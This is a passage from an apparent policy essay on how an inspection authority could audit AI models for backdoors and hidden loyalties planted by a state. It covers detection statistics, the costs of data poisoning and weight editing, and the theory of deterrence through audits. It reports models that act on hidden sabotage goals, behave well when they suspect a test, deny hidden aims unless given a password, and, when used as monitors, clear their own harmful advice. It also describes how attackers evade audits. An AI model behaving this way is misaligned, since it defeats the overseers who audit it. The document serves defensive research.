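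These proofs give the authority good reason to reject any assurance that its model contains no implant, but little reason to give up auditing, since none of them shows that a state that can only poison training data can hide from auditors who hold the weights. People who build detection tools are similarly cautious. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that no complex system can guarantee that every risk is eliminated, but that repeatable checks can make harmful behaviour materially less likely. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He adds that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights.

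### Detection rates from a few test cases

Even without proof, the authority can use a seeded test to estimate how often its auditors find an implant that is there, but a small test gives a very imprecise estimate. The auditor in the study by Treutlein and colleagues caught all three saboteurs, an observed detection rate of 100%, but an auditor who catches only 40% of saboteurs would also catch all three in about one of every 16 such tests.

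If the true detection rate is d, the chance of catching all k planted models is d^k. For k = 3, this is below 5% only when d is below 37%. Catching three out of three therefore supports a detection rate of at least 37%, at 95% confidence. Catching twenty out of twenty supports at least 86%, and one miss would lower that to 78%. To support a detection rate of at least 95% at the same confidence, the auditors would have to catch 59 out of 59, and for 99%, 299 out of 299.

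The 95% level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on early medical trials, recommends a formula that lets researchers choose another level, which may matter when samples are small. At 80% confidence, three detections out of three would support a detection rate of at least 58%. The authority could reasonably accept that for a model that sorts correspondence but not for one that closes cases.

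The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor cleared both benign models, but with only two cases, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence.

These calculations assume that the planted models are independent random draws from all the implants the authority has to worry about. The three saboteurs were not such a sample, because all were overt and all were variants of one Claude model. Treutlein and colleagues name harder cases for future work, including models that conceal their aims and models whose work is only slightly poor, so that nobody could call it sabotage. An authority that caught 299 out of 299 crude backdoors would learn little about whether it could catch the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built. A state that learned what a seeded test contained could also build something else.

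### Models that recognise a test

A language model can pick up cues that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. One of the saboteurs in the same study did something close to this when a simulated employee pressed it to release another AI model without authorisation. In its written reasoning, the saboteur referred to its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the situation was real or a test. It reasoned that if this was a test, following the rules might earn it more autonomy for real sabotage later. It refused the request, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have recorded good behaviour.

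A model with a fixed-trigger backdoor does not need to recognize tests, because the backdoor stays inactive in any test that lacks the trigger. Recognizing tests is more useful to a model with a broad loyalty. Submitting the same declaration under different countries' names would not expose the loyalty if the model noticed that the declarations were invented, perhaps because they were too tidy. A million clean tests would then show only how the model treats files it takes for tests, and the 3/n limit would not apply to real files.

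In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and how well models can distinguish an evaluation from real use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened that sensitivity. METR also found some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and had the impression that there might be more.

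Anthropic has reported a more serious miss. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. The incidents show that a developer can examine its own model, with better access than any outside body is likely to get, and still miss something serious. They do not establish that the models had recognised the audit, and Anthropic did not attribute the behaviour to an implant.

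*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, argues that high confidence from evaluations alone would require "extraordinarily broad coverage". Evaluators would have to check every high-risk situation that worried them, and would also need a way to rule out evaluation awareness. FAR.AI puts more hope in tools that read a model's internal states, and built several models to show why checking outputs is not enough. One always used the word "incidentally" when it answered physics questions. It denied having a hidden goal under aggressive questioning, and admitted to one only when the questioner supplied a password.

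Another of these models shows a risk for authorities that use AI agents as auditors. When it was used to monitor for dangerous answers, it judged nearly all of them accurately but always rated its own advice on biological weapons as safe, even though the transcripts didn't identify which model had written them. If an authority's auditing agent was derived from the same tampered model as the one under audit, the agent might fail to report an implant they share.

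### How far suspicion should fall

A clean result is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should lower the authority's suspicion. The calculation starts from the prior, which is the probability of an implant before the audit. It also requires the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, the share of clean models that the audit wrongly flags:

P(implant | clean result) = prior × (1 − d) / [prior × (1 − d) + (1 − prior) × (1 − f)]

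Suppose 500 of 10,000 models (5%) contain an implant. An audit with a 60% detection rate finds 300 of these and misses 200. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 clean models and passes the other 9,025. Of the 9,225 models with a clean result, 200 contain an implant, or 2.2%. If the detection rate is only 10%, the audit misses 450 implants and the share is 4.7%, so a clean result should leave the authority almost as suspicious as it was before the audit.

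The next table gives the probability that a model has an implant after a clean result, for three illustrative priors and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detection rates of 37% and 86% are the lowest that three detections in three trials and twenty in twenty support, respectively.

| Detection rate | Prior of 1% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 28.9% |
| 37% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 22.1% |
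| 60% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 15.3% |
| 86% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.9% |

The prior matters at least as much as the quality of the audit, and nobody has the statistics to calculate it. The authority has to judge how much the member state stood to gain, whether it had access to the data or the weights, and whether the prospect of an audit had deterred it. Two officials who agree that the detection rate is 60% but start from different priors could still arrive at probabilities of 0.4% and 15.3% after a clean result. The false-alarm rate has much less effect on what a clean result shows. Raising it from 5% to 20% increases the 2.2% figure only to 2.6%.

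A second audit lowers the probability further only if it can find implants that the first one missed. If the two audits fail independently and each has a detection rate of 60%, two clean results lower a prior of 5% to 0.9%. If the second audit uses the same methods and has the same blind spots, the probability stays at 2.2%, where the first audit left it.

An average detection rate can also hide which kind of implant is still likely. Suppose crude backdoors and narrow loyalties each have a 2.5% probability before the audit, which catches 90% of the backdoors but only 10% of the loyalties. A clean result then lowers the overall probability of an implant from 5% to 2.7%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the backdoors, which fall to 0.3%, while the loyalties fall only to 2.4%. If a state knows the audit's weaknesses, the authority should use the 10% detection rate instead of the average.

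## How audits make an implant more expensive for a state

A state that knows where an audit is weak still has to build an implant that exploits the weakness, and then keep it working. Where nobody audits, building an implant can be very cheap. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and let users bypass its safety guardrails. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in a freely available model using a public dataset and a rented processor.

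Auditing makes the state's work harder at several points between its first access and the day the implant acts. The state will take the easiest route that remains open, so these difficulties do not simply add up. If the authority makes it twice as hard to swap the finished weights but leaves the training data unguarded, the state will poison the data.

### Entry

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that a state could instil a sophisticated loyalty in a model just by poisoning public text, because such a loyalty may require more precise changes to behaviour than an outsider can make that way. The state would probably need an insider with access to the post-training data.

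Much of what auditing adds here is record-keeping. If two people must approve every change to a dataset, and the storage system keeps a log that nobody can erase, a state can't secretly alter the data by bribing one engineer. If each attempt to recruit an employee had a 10% chance of exposing the operation (an invented figure), needing two recruits would raise the risk to 19% before anyone touched the data. The log would also be evidence against the recruits for years, which may make people harder to recruit.

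Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override such controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A state that has recruited an executive may therefore face very little extra difficulty.

### Training data

Developers filter their training data, and Banerjee and Aarne estimate how much a good filter would cost an attacker. They start from an experiment in which 250 documents, averaging 1,150 tokens each, were enough to backdoor a model. They then imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text:

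- Poison needed without a filter: 250 × 1,150 ≈ 287,000 tokens
- Poison needed with the filter, which lets one token in 1,000 through: 287,000 × 1,000 = 287 million tokens
- Size of the training corpus: 5 trillion × 20 = 100 trillion tokens
- Poisoned share of the corpus: about 0.0003%

With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker needs only about 29 million tokens.

The estimate depends on generous assumptions. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the estimate assumes that a model nearly 400 times larger needs no more poison. It is for a basic backdoor rather than a loyalty. It also assumes that the filter never rejects unpoisoned text, which Banerjee and Aarne call unrealistic.

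A thousandfold increase brings the total to 287 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 novels, which a state could have an AI model write for very little money. It would be harder to place 250,000 documents where the developer will collect them without making them look connected. The filter would also catch about 249,750 of them, and any one could expose the operation if somebody read it. They would be harder to find if the filter also rejected honest text. If it wrongly rejected 0.1% of that text, the reject pile would grow by 100 billion tokens, and only about one token in 350 would be the state's.

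A skilled attacker may not need the extra volume. Banerjee and Aarne cite Phantom Transfer, a poisoning method whose samples got past an AI judge that had a full description of the attack. Another recent technique leaves both the trigger and the behaviour out of the training data, and the model learns them by generalising. A related effect, subliminal learning, passes a trait from one model to another through harmless-looking data, but only if both derive from the same base model. A state that wanted to exploit this effect would first have to obtain that base model, perhaps by theft.

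Lamerton and Roger tested a simpler defence against the loyalty they had planted. They mixed their doctored conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 transcripts at random from each mixture, and had an AI model rate how concerning each transcript was from 1 to 5.

| Doctored share of the training data | Transcripts with the top rating | Doctored transcripts among them |
|---|---|---|
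| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Lamerton and Roger argue that even at the lowest share of doctored conversations, one flagged transcript is enough to start an investigation. But the counts are very small, and in each mixture two harmless transcripts also received the top rating. The doctored conversations were also conspicuous because they encouraged users towards acts such as political violence and sabotage, whereas the member state's examples would be dull assessments of electricity records that reach the wrong conclusion.

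The method also depends on the poison being a fairly large part of the data. At the 0.0003% in the filter estimate, auditors would have to sample about 350,000 documents to expect a single poisoned one. If 2% of honest documents drew the top rating, as in this test, auditors would also have about 7,000 false alarms to check. Random sampling therefore suits the smaller post-training collections better, and a state would most likely have to use these to plant a loyalty anyway. Diluting the poison did little to protect the models. When the same number of exposures to doctored examples was spread through more ordinary text, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the test conversations meant to activate it, compared with about 70% without dilution.

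### Finished weights and the record of them

A state with access to the finished model can plant an implant without tampering with the training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that someone who could alter a model's stored weights could plant a hidden command by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside the network. The edited models behaved almost exactly like the originals on ordinary work.

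This attack takes few resources to carry out but is easy to expose if the auditors have reference weights. A hash shows only that two files differ, so it doesn't help once the owner has legitimately retrained the model. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where they differ and by how much. Ordinary retraining changes many weights slightly, whereas Zeng and colleagues found that their edits changed a few groups of weights by a lot. They advise model suppliers to compare each model with the base model it supposedly came from, and Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and again after every update. An implant introduced through doctored training examples would probably be much harder to spot this way, because its changes to the weights would be mixed in with those from legitimate training.

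Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that needs no reference copy. It looks for five statistical oddities in the weights, and it flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. At these rates, if one model in a hundred had such an edit, fewer than one in ten of the models the authority flagged would be edited.

Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at the software company Exabeam, objected to Microsoft's advice to use AI agents as auditors. He complained in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's article gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs". That complaint is fair to the article but less so to the research paper, which gives laboratory rates. He also pointed out that catching experimental edits does not show that the scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. This applies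 to both the article and the paper, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their detector only on the kind of edit they had studied.

Comparison with reference weights is harder to evade, because any edit makes the model's weights differ from the reference copy. The state would have to tamper with the model before the authority makes that copy, replace the copy later, or get control of the key the authority uses to sign it. If a separate organisation in another country holds the copy, the state has to run a second operation against different people and keep both operations secret.

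Companies that use signed models still have to trust somebody. Zeng and colleagues note that a signature shows who signed a model and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA nevertheless tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior", because testing cannot show whether a file is the one its developer published.

An operator could show auditors a clean copy of a model and then use a different copy to answer requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. The overhead is about 72 times per processor compared with running the model normally. That would probably be too high for the authority to require proofs for every file, but it might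 demand them for a few files chosen at random after the model has answered. These proofs would not detect an implant already in the approved weights.

### The audit itself

An audit that finds simple implants pushes the state towards complicated ones. AI News reports that a scanner developed by Microsoft raised no false alarms on 13 benign models and, in a test with models that wrote insecure code, recovered working triggers for most of the doctored ones. But the scanner looks for fixed triggers, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers might switch to triggers that depend on context, which are harder to reconstruct.

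Lamerton and Roger's experiments give some idea of how much harder that switch makes the training. As a comparison for the loyalty, they trained the same medium-sized model to praise the politician whenever a certain sentence appeared. This fixed-trigger backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples. The loyalty took the full training set of about 60,000 conversations, about 67 times as many, and still activated only about 70% of the time.

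Many of those conversations taught the model when not to act on the loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger left out the examples of refusing, the model acted on the loyalty slightly more often, in 77% of suitable conversations. But it also acted on it in 22% of conversations where the activation condition was missing and in 19% of those about a different politician. An auditor would find such a model much more easily.

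The simple backdoor, too, fired at first on inputs that did not contain the trigger. It did so on 21% of them at around 1,000 examples, and the rate had fallen to 1% only by 16,000. A state could perhaps have stopped at 900 examples if it expected no audit, but would have needed many more if it expected even a casual inspection.

These ratios come from one small model and one pair of behaviours, and Lamerton and Roger did not search for the smallest amount of data that would install the loyalty. An AI model can write 60,000 conversations cheaply, but the state's insider has to get them into the developer's files, where they are more conspicuous than 900 would be. In return, the state gets an implant that black-box auditors almost never find unless they have the principal's name.

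### Later updates

The authority will retrain its model from time to time. The state cannot be sure that its implant will survive, but the evidence so far suggests that the authority should not count on routine updates to remove it. Microsoft recounts earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted backdoors. Zeng and colleagues cite research by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which backdoors from poisoned pre-training data survived later training on clean data.

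If the authority replaces the model with a successor trained from scratch on other data, the state has to insert its implant again, unless the old model helps produce the new training data and passes the loyalty on through it. Banerjee and Aarne consider this transfer a real danger and recommend recording which model generated each synthetic sample.

Every new operation carries its own risk of exposure. Suppose the risk is 20% each time, again an invented figure. Over five generations of the model, the state would have a 67% chance of being caught at least once. Its insider must also stay in the job, keep the necessary access, and remain willing to help. Requiring each model to pass its own audit may therefore create more risk and work for the state than a single audit of higher quality, particularly if the auditors change their methods between audits.

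### Concealment against usefulness

The state could reduce the risk of detection by making the implant act less often. Suppose the authority processes a million files a year, and its auditors test the model on 10,000 files chosen at random and recognise misbehaviour whenever it occurs. The next table shows how the model's chance of passing the audit changes with the share of files that activate the implant.

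| Share of files that activate the implant | Chance of passing the audit | Activations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

A state that wants to bias hundreds of decisions a year will almost certainly fail this audit, but a member state that wants to hide one data centre needs only one activation of the implant and can pass comfortably. Audits of this kind therefore protect the authority's work as a whole much better than they protect any single case, and a single case may be all the state cares about.

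A trigger that the state controls only partly escapes the trade-off. Random tests will almost never contain it, and a member state can deliver it in the declarations it fills in, while an outside power would need somebody to slip it into the files. But the state has to choose the trigger and the behaviour before training ends, and it cannot revise them afterwards. An implant that responds to a file number stops working if the authority's clerks start renumbering files on arrival. The implant also can't help the state with a problem that nobody foresaw, such as a satellite image of a second building.

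A loyalty could in principle adapt to such changes, but the only loyalties researchers have measured adapt poorly. Lamerton and Roger's diluted models acted on the loyalty in more than half of the prepared test conversations. When Petri, the automated auditor, held its own conversations with them, the loyalty appeared in only 3 of 300 audits, and in all three Petri was given both the politician's identity and the activation condition. This is a failure for the audit, but it also means that the model would rarely do anything for the politician in conversations that differed from its training. Lamerton and Roger think that a well-resourced attacker with better data could close the gap. That seems likely, though collecting the data would take time and expertise.

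The state also has trouble finding out whether its implant works. It can practise on a similar model at home, but if it tests the authority's own model too often, it creates the evidence that auditors look for. If the implant activated 70% of the time, the state would have to build the data centre knowing there was a 30% chance that the model would flag the site as usual.

### Which costs a state feels

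Making an implant cost more money would do little to deter a state. Banerjee and Aarne list states as having minimal budget constraints. If auditing raised the price of an implant from $1 million to $10 million, the implant would move from the budget of a criminal group to that of a leading state-sponsored group on Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scale. That would shut out criminals, who had little interest in implants anyway, but would have little effect on the most capable states, which can pay for many such operations every year.

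A larger increase in cost could change a state's decision. These states reserve billion-dollar efforts for a few top priorities, so an implant that needed one would have to displace another project. A state might not make that trade to hide one data centre, but it probably would to gain lasting influence over every inspection under the agreement. A smaller member state might be unable to make such an implant at any price.

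A state runs short of other resources well before it runs short of money. It has a limited number of zero-days, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that it may not want to waste them on a lower-priority target. A defender who discovers the intrusion can have the flaw repaired, and the state then can't use it in other operations either. Insiders are even scarcer. A state cannot simply buy a second engineer with the right access, and if the first one is caught, his colleagues will be more careful about whom they talk to.

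Time may be the state's tightest limit. The developer's schedule determines when the post-training data close and when the authority takes its reference copy, and a state that misses those dates must wait for the next model. Meanwhile, satellites photograph the building as it goes up. A requirement that delays an implant by six months could stop this state even if the extra work cost almost nothing.

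Auditing is expensive for the defender too, and some measures burden the defender more than the state. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of the security controls they recommend slow a developer's work considerably, which discourages companies from adopting them. A filter that discards large amounts of good training data is a poor choice if it only makes the state write a thousand times as much text, which the state can do at trivial expense. Two-person approval and a reference copy held elsewhere seem better, because they force the state to involve more people, any of whom might talk. Whether that is enough to deter the state depends on how much it values the implant and what it would lose if someone talked.

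## When the risk of detection is enough to stop a state

A short calculation shows how likely detection must be before a state does better to leave the model alone.

### The deterrence condition

The calculation uses four amounts, all in the same arbitrary units, and two probabilities:

- V is the value of a working implant to the state.
- K is the cost of making and inserting it, which the state pays whether or not it works.
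- p is the chance that someone finds the implant before it pays off.
- a is the chance that the victims then trace it to the state and respond.
- L is what the response costs the state.
- U is the net value of the state's best alternative, which may be to do nothing.

With probability 1 − p, nobody finds the implant in time and the state gains V. With probability p somebody does, and the state then loses L with probability a. After subtracting K, an attempt is worth on average

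(1 − p)V − K − paL

The state holds back if this is less than U. Collecting the terms that contain p gives V − K − U < p(V + aL), and therefore

p > (V − K − U) / (V + aL)

The fraction on the right is the threshold that the probability of detection has to exceed. Suppose V is 100, K is 10, a is 0.5, and the state has no useful alternative, so U is 0. If the state would lose 400 from the response, the threshold is 90 / 300, or 30%. Each later row of the table changes one of these figures.

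| Situation | Change | Calculation | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe response | None (L = 400) | 90 / 300 | 30% |
| Mild response | L = 40 | 90 / 120 | 75% |
| Nobody responds | a = 0 | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Good alternative | U = 30 | 60 / 300 | 20% |
| Costlier implant | K = 40 | 60 / 300 | 20% |
| More valuable implant | V = 500 | 490 / 700 | 70% |

The figures are invented, but they show how much deterrence depends on the response to detection as well as on the audit. An audit that finds half of such implants in time would stop the state if the response inflicted a loss of 400 units, but not if the loss were 40. If nobody responds, the state risks only the 10 units it has spent, so it breaks even with a one-in-ten chance of success. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in 58% of runs on average, which would be more than enough to deter a state that fears a severe response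 but far too little if it fears none.

The audit also has to be better when the implant is worth more to the state. If the authority lets its model close cases without human review, the implant might be worth 500 to the state instead of 100, and an audit with a 50% chance of finding it would no longer be enough to deter the state.

### Other routes to the same end

Raising the cost of an implant by 30 lowers the risk of detection needed to deter a state exactly as much as giving the state an alternative worth 30. But a state deterred by the cost may do nothing, whereas a state with a good alternative will use it. For example, it might disguise a data centre as a steelworks, and the authority would miss the building even though the state had given up on the implant.

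Closing off the alternative can make an implant more attractive. If better site inspections ruin the steelworks plan, U falls from 30 to 0 and the threshold rises from 20% to 30%. An audit with a 25% chance of finding the implant would then no longer deter the state. The authority would have to improve the audit along with the inspections.

Some alternatives involve the same model. Banerjee and Aarne describe how attackers could coax biased answers out of a model that keeps learning from its users, then give those answers "thumbs up" ratings. This would gradually shift the model's behaviour without any break-in, and an audit before release would come too early to catch it. An attacker could also degrade a model's overall abilities. The member state would benefit from a model that read all satellite images badly, though Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance checks to expose such sabotage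 fairly easily.

### The state's own estimate

In the deterrence condition, p is the state's own estimate of the risk of detection. A state that puts the risk at 10% will go ahead even if the auditors would find its implant 70% of the time. It may base its estimate on published tests, reports from its insiders, or news of other governments' failures. A government that read Lamerton and Roger's results, in which black-box auditors without the politician's name found nothing, might put the risk from such an audit close to zero.

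A state can be deterred even if it is unsure how well the authority's audit works. If it thinks the audit is equally likely to catch 10% or 70% of implants like its own, its average estimate is 40%, which is above the 30% threshold. If it then learns from an insider that the true rate is 10%, it is no longer deterred.

The state can also rehearse by building several implants at home, running every published audit tool against them and keeping the one that passes. Suppose the authority's audit combines public methods that catch 50% of implants with secret methods that independently catch 20%. Together they catch 60%, because both miss an implant 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. If rehearsal lets the state defeat the public methods completely, only the 20% from the secret methods remains, and the state goes ahead. If the secret methods caught 40%, they would deter the state on their own.

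Rehearsal still leaves the state with some uncertainty, because its practice model may differ from the authority's model and the auditors may have changed their tools. But an authority estimating how well it deters a capable state should count only the methods that the state can't practise against.

The condition also leaves out discovery after the implant has influenced the decision the state targeted. The state then keeps its gain but may still face a response. If it expects a 20% chance of late discovery, its expected loss rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 400 = 40, and the threshold for early detection falls from 30% to about 17%. Keeping old models and access logs for later investigators can therefore deter a state even if the investigators find the implant too late to protect the decision.

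### Repeated attempts and risk appetite

A state that faces no response when it is discovered can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 75% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one of five goes undetected is 76%. Each attempt is worth 25 − 10 = 15 to the state on average, so it has no reason to stop after a failure.

The prospect of a severe response makes every attempt risky, but it may work only once, because an expelled member state has less to lose. If its possible loss has fallen from 400 to 40, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 30% to 75%. However, expulsion might remove the access it needs for another attempt, which would increase K.

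Leaders differ in how they treat risk. A cautious government that gives a possible loss of 400 the weight of 800 would hold back once the risk exceeded 18%. A leader who expects to fall from power if inspectors find the data centre would accept a much higher risk. If the discovery would cost him a further 100, a working implant is worth 200 to him, and his threshold is 190 / 400, or about 48%. The authority may know that a government is desperate but have no idea how much this changes the figures.

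### Random audits

Since deterrence needs only a sufficient risk, the authority does not have to audit every model in depth. Suppose a deep audit catches 70% of the implants that a state might plant and a routine one catches 10%. If the authority gives a randomly chosen share x of its models the deep audit, the overall chance is

p = 0.7x + 0.1(1 − x)

The risk of detection exceeds 30% when x, the share of models that receive a deep audit, is more than one third. That would be enough to deter a state that fears a severe response. Even deep audits of every model would not deter a state with a threshold of 75%.

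Mathematicians studying arms control worked out why the choice has to be unpredictable. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes early work by Dresher and Kuhn on arms-reduction treaties that one side wants to violate secretly while the other plans inspections. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), von Stengel sets out Dresher's game, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to inspect. The other side can see each inspection happen and violates the treaty at most once. An inspection catches a violation only if both occur in the same period, and in Dresher's version a violator who is caught loses as much as it would have gained by succeeding.

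In the authority's terms, there might be four model updates a year and money for one deep audit. If the auditors always came in spring, the state would tamper with the summer update. Von Stengel's formula gives the best odds for the inspector:

| Update | Chance of an audit, if the authority has not used it yet |
|---|---|
| First | 20% |
| Second | 25% |
| Third | 33% |
| Fourth | 100% |

At these odds, the state gains nothing by tampering now instead of waiting. The deterrence condition gives the same result for the first update. If success gains the state 1, punishment loses it 1, and the attempt itself uses no resources, it would take a 50% risk of detection to deter a state with no other opportunity. Waiting for a better moment is worth 0.6 to this state, so a 20% risk is enough to make it wait: (1 − 0.6) / (1 + 1) = 20%.

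Maschler, who developed Dresher's game further, showed that the inspector gains by committing to such odds publicly, perhaps with a roulette wheel whose probabilities the other side can verify. The other side then complies while any inspections remain and violates once none are left. In the example, the authority uses up its audit before the final update in 60% of years, and in those years the state tampers afterwards.

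The authority can avoid this by drawing lots separately for each update, so that an audit in spring does not make one in summer less likely. It would need a budget reserve in case it has to audit several updates in one year. Unlike the violations in Dresher's game, an implant can stay in the weights, where a later audit may find it. This helps the authority unless the state needs the implant only briefly.

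Nuclear inspectors have to consider how long a violation continues as well as whether they find it. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) analyses a period, such as a year, with three possible dates for one surprise inspection and a final check that never fails. A state that violates gains a fixed amount for each interval before detection. If the inspector chooses the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, a violation lasts at most 11/6 intervals on average, whenever it starts. The state therefore complies if the penalty is more than 11/6 times the gain per interval.

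A loyalty that biases a model's decisions month after month resembles this kind of violation, because the state loses most of its gain if the loyalty is discovered early. But no final check on a model is certain to succeed, so the authority cannot promise that a violation will end by a given date.

Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that inspectors can often estimate the other side's gains and losses only very roughly. In many of their games, the same random schedule is best whether or not it deters the other side, so the inspector can use it without knowing whether it will. Setting the overall level of effort is harder, because the detection probability needed to deter a state depends on that state's incentives, and no single figure fits several states whose incentives differ. When administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency looked for such a figure, the statistician Carl Bennett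 commented that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". An authority that used a detection probability of 30% for all its members would face the same objection from anyone who knew that deterring one of them took 75%.

### Secret tests and visible ones

A state can prepare for an audit it knows about, so secret tests are likely to catch more implants. But a test the state has never heard of cannot deter it. If a secret audit catches 70% of implants, a state that expects a much weaker audit will still attempt an implant, and it will succeed three times in ten.

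The theory of inspection games supports making inspection procedures known to the inspected side. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat the inspector as a leader who announces a strategy and commits to it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector tells the other side its procedures in advance, and conclude that the other side will then comply with the rules under reasonable assumptions.

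That advice applies only partly to AI models, because a state that knows how an audit works can redesign an implant until the published tools miss it. Studying the inspectors' scales gives a state no similar way to shrink a stockpile of nuclear material. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the details of data filters secret, which makes it harder for an attacker to write poisoned data that passes them. They suggest dividing the work among teams so that no insider knows the whole system. However, this may produce worse filters, and it concentrates knowledge in a few people.

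The authority could publish the odds of a deep audit, the response it has agreed on and its results in seeded tests, while keeping secret which methods it will use on which model. The state would then know enough about the risk to be deterred, but could not properly prepare for the audit. It would still have to believe the published figures, which an authority that wants to look strong has a reason to exaggerate. Independent witnesses at the seeded tests and a public draw for the deep audits would make the figures more credible.

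### Field evidence on audits and corruption

No study has measured whether model audits deter states, but economists have run large experiments on whether audits deter officials from stealing public money. Like a state hiding an objective in a model, a corrupt official acts in secret and has some idea of what auditors look for.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money, typically about $8,800 each. After the money had been awarded but before building began, randomly selected villages learned that government auditors would certainly come. The others faced the usual 4% or so chance of an audit. To measure theft independently, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, and surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimates with what each village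 claimed to have spent.

In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the reported spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. Most of Olken's estimates put the reduction at around eight percentage points, though one was only 4.8. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Some villages had also been audited during construction, mainly to show that the threat was real, but the effect there was no different. This suggests that the threat of an audit reduced the missing spending, rather than any corrections the auditors ordered.

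Guaranteeing an audit did not guarantee that theft would be detected, let alone punished. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. The auditors read out their findings at a public village meeting, and audits reduced missing spending most where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending would fall to about 6% in such villages. In the deterrence condition, p was well below 1 despite the high chance of an audit, and a and L made a large difference.

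The audits may also have shifted some of the corruption into hiring, which they did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. On average, about 30% of households had such work. Olken calls the evidence for nepotism suggestive, because officials who feared an audit might also have hired relatives as workers they could trust. If it was nepotism, the officials acted much like a state that stops tampering with a model's weights because auditors check them, and manipulates user ratings instead.

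Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to examine how they spent federal money. The average chance of selection in any one lottery was 1.3%. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with others that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and a past audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. The peer-reviewed version (2018) reports the same two figures.

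Both groups had faced the same odds of an audit, so Avis and colleagues infer that being audited changed mayors' beliefs about the risk. News of audits elsewhere seems to have had a similar effect. In places with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%. A state might likewise learn more from seeing another government exposed than from the authority's published detection rate.

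In an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, which Avis and colleagues summarise, the audit agency told 120 Brazilian municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

Audits in Puerto Rico, however, reduced corruption when their reports came out just before an election, but the effect later disappeared. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats rather than mayors under the Brazilian programme. The only short-run improvement they found was in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. Audits may therefore do less than an authority expects to deter the insiders whose help a state would need.

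### Why states may respond differently

The threat of prison for mayors who steal public money seems to explain much of the effect in Brazil. Avis and colleagues built a model of mayors' decisions and attributed 94% of the reduction to penalties other than losing elections, such as legal punishment and damage to reputation. In their simulations, increasing these penalties by 5% reduced corruption by about 20%. A five-percentage-point increase in the chance that voters would learn of corruption reduced it by 9% among first-term mayors, but by only 1% among second-term mayors, who could not stand again.

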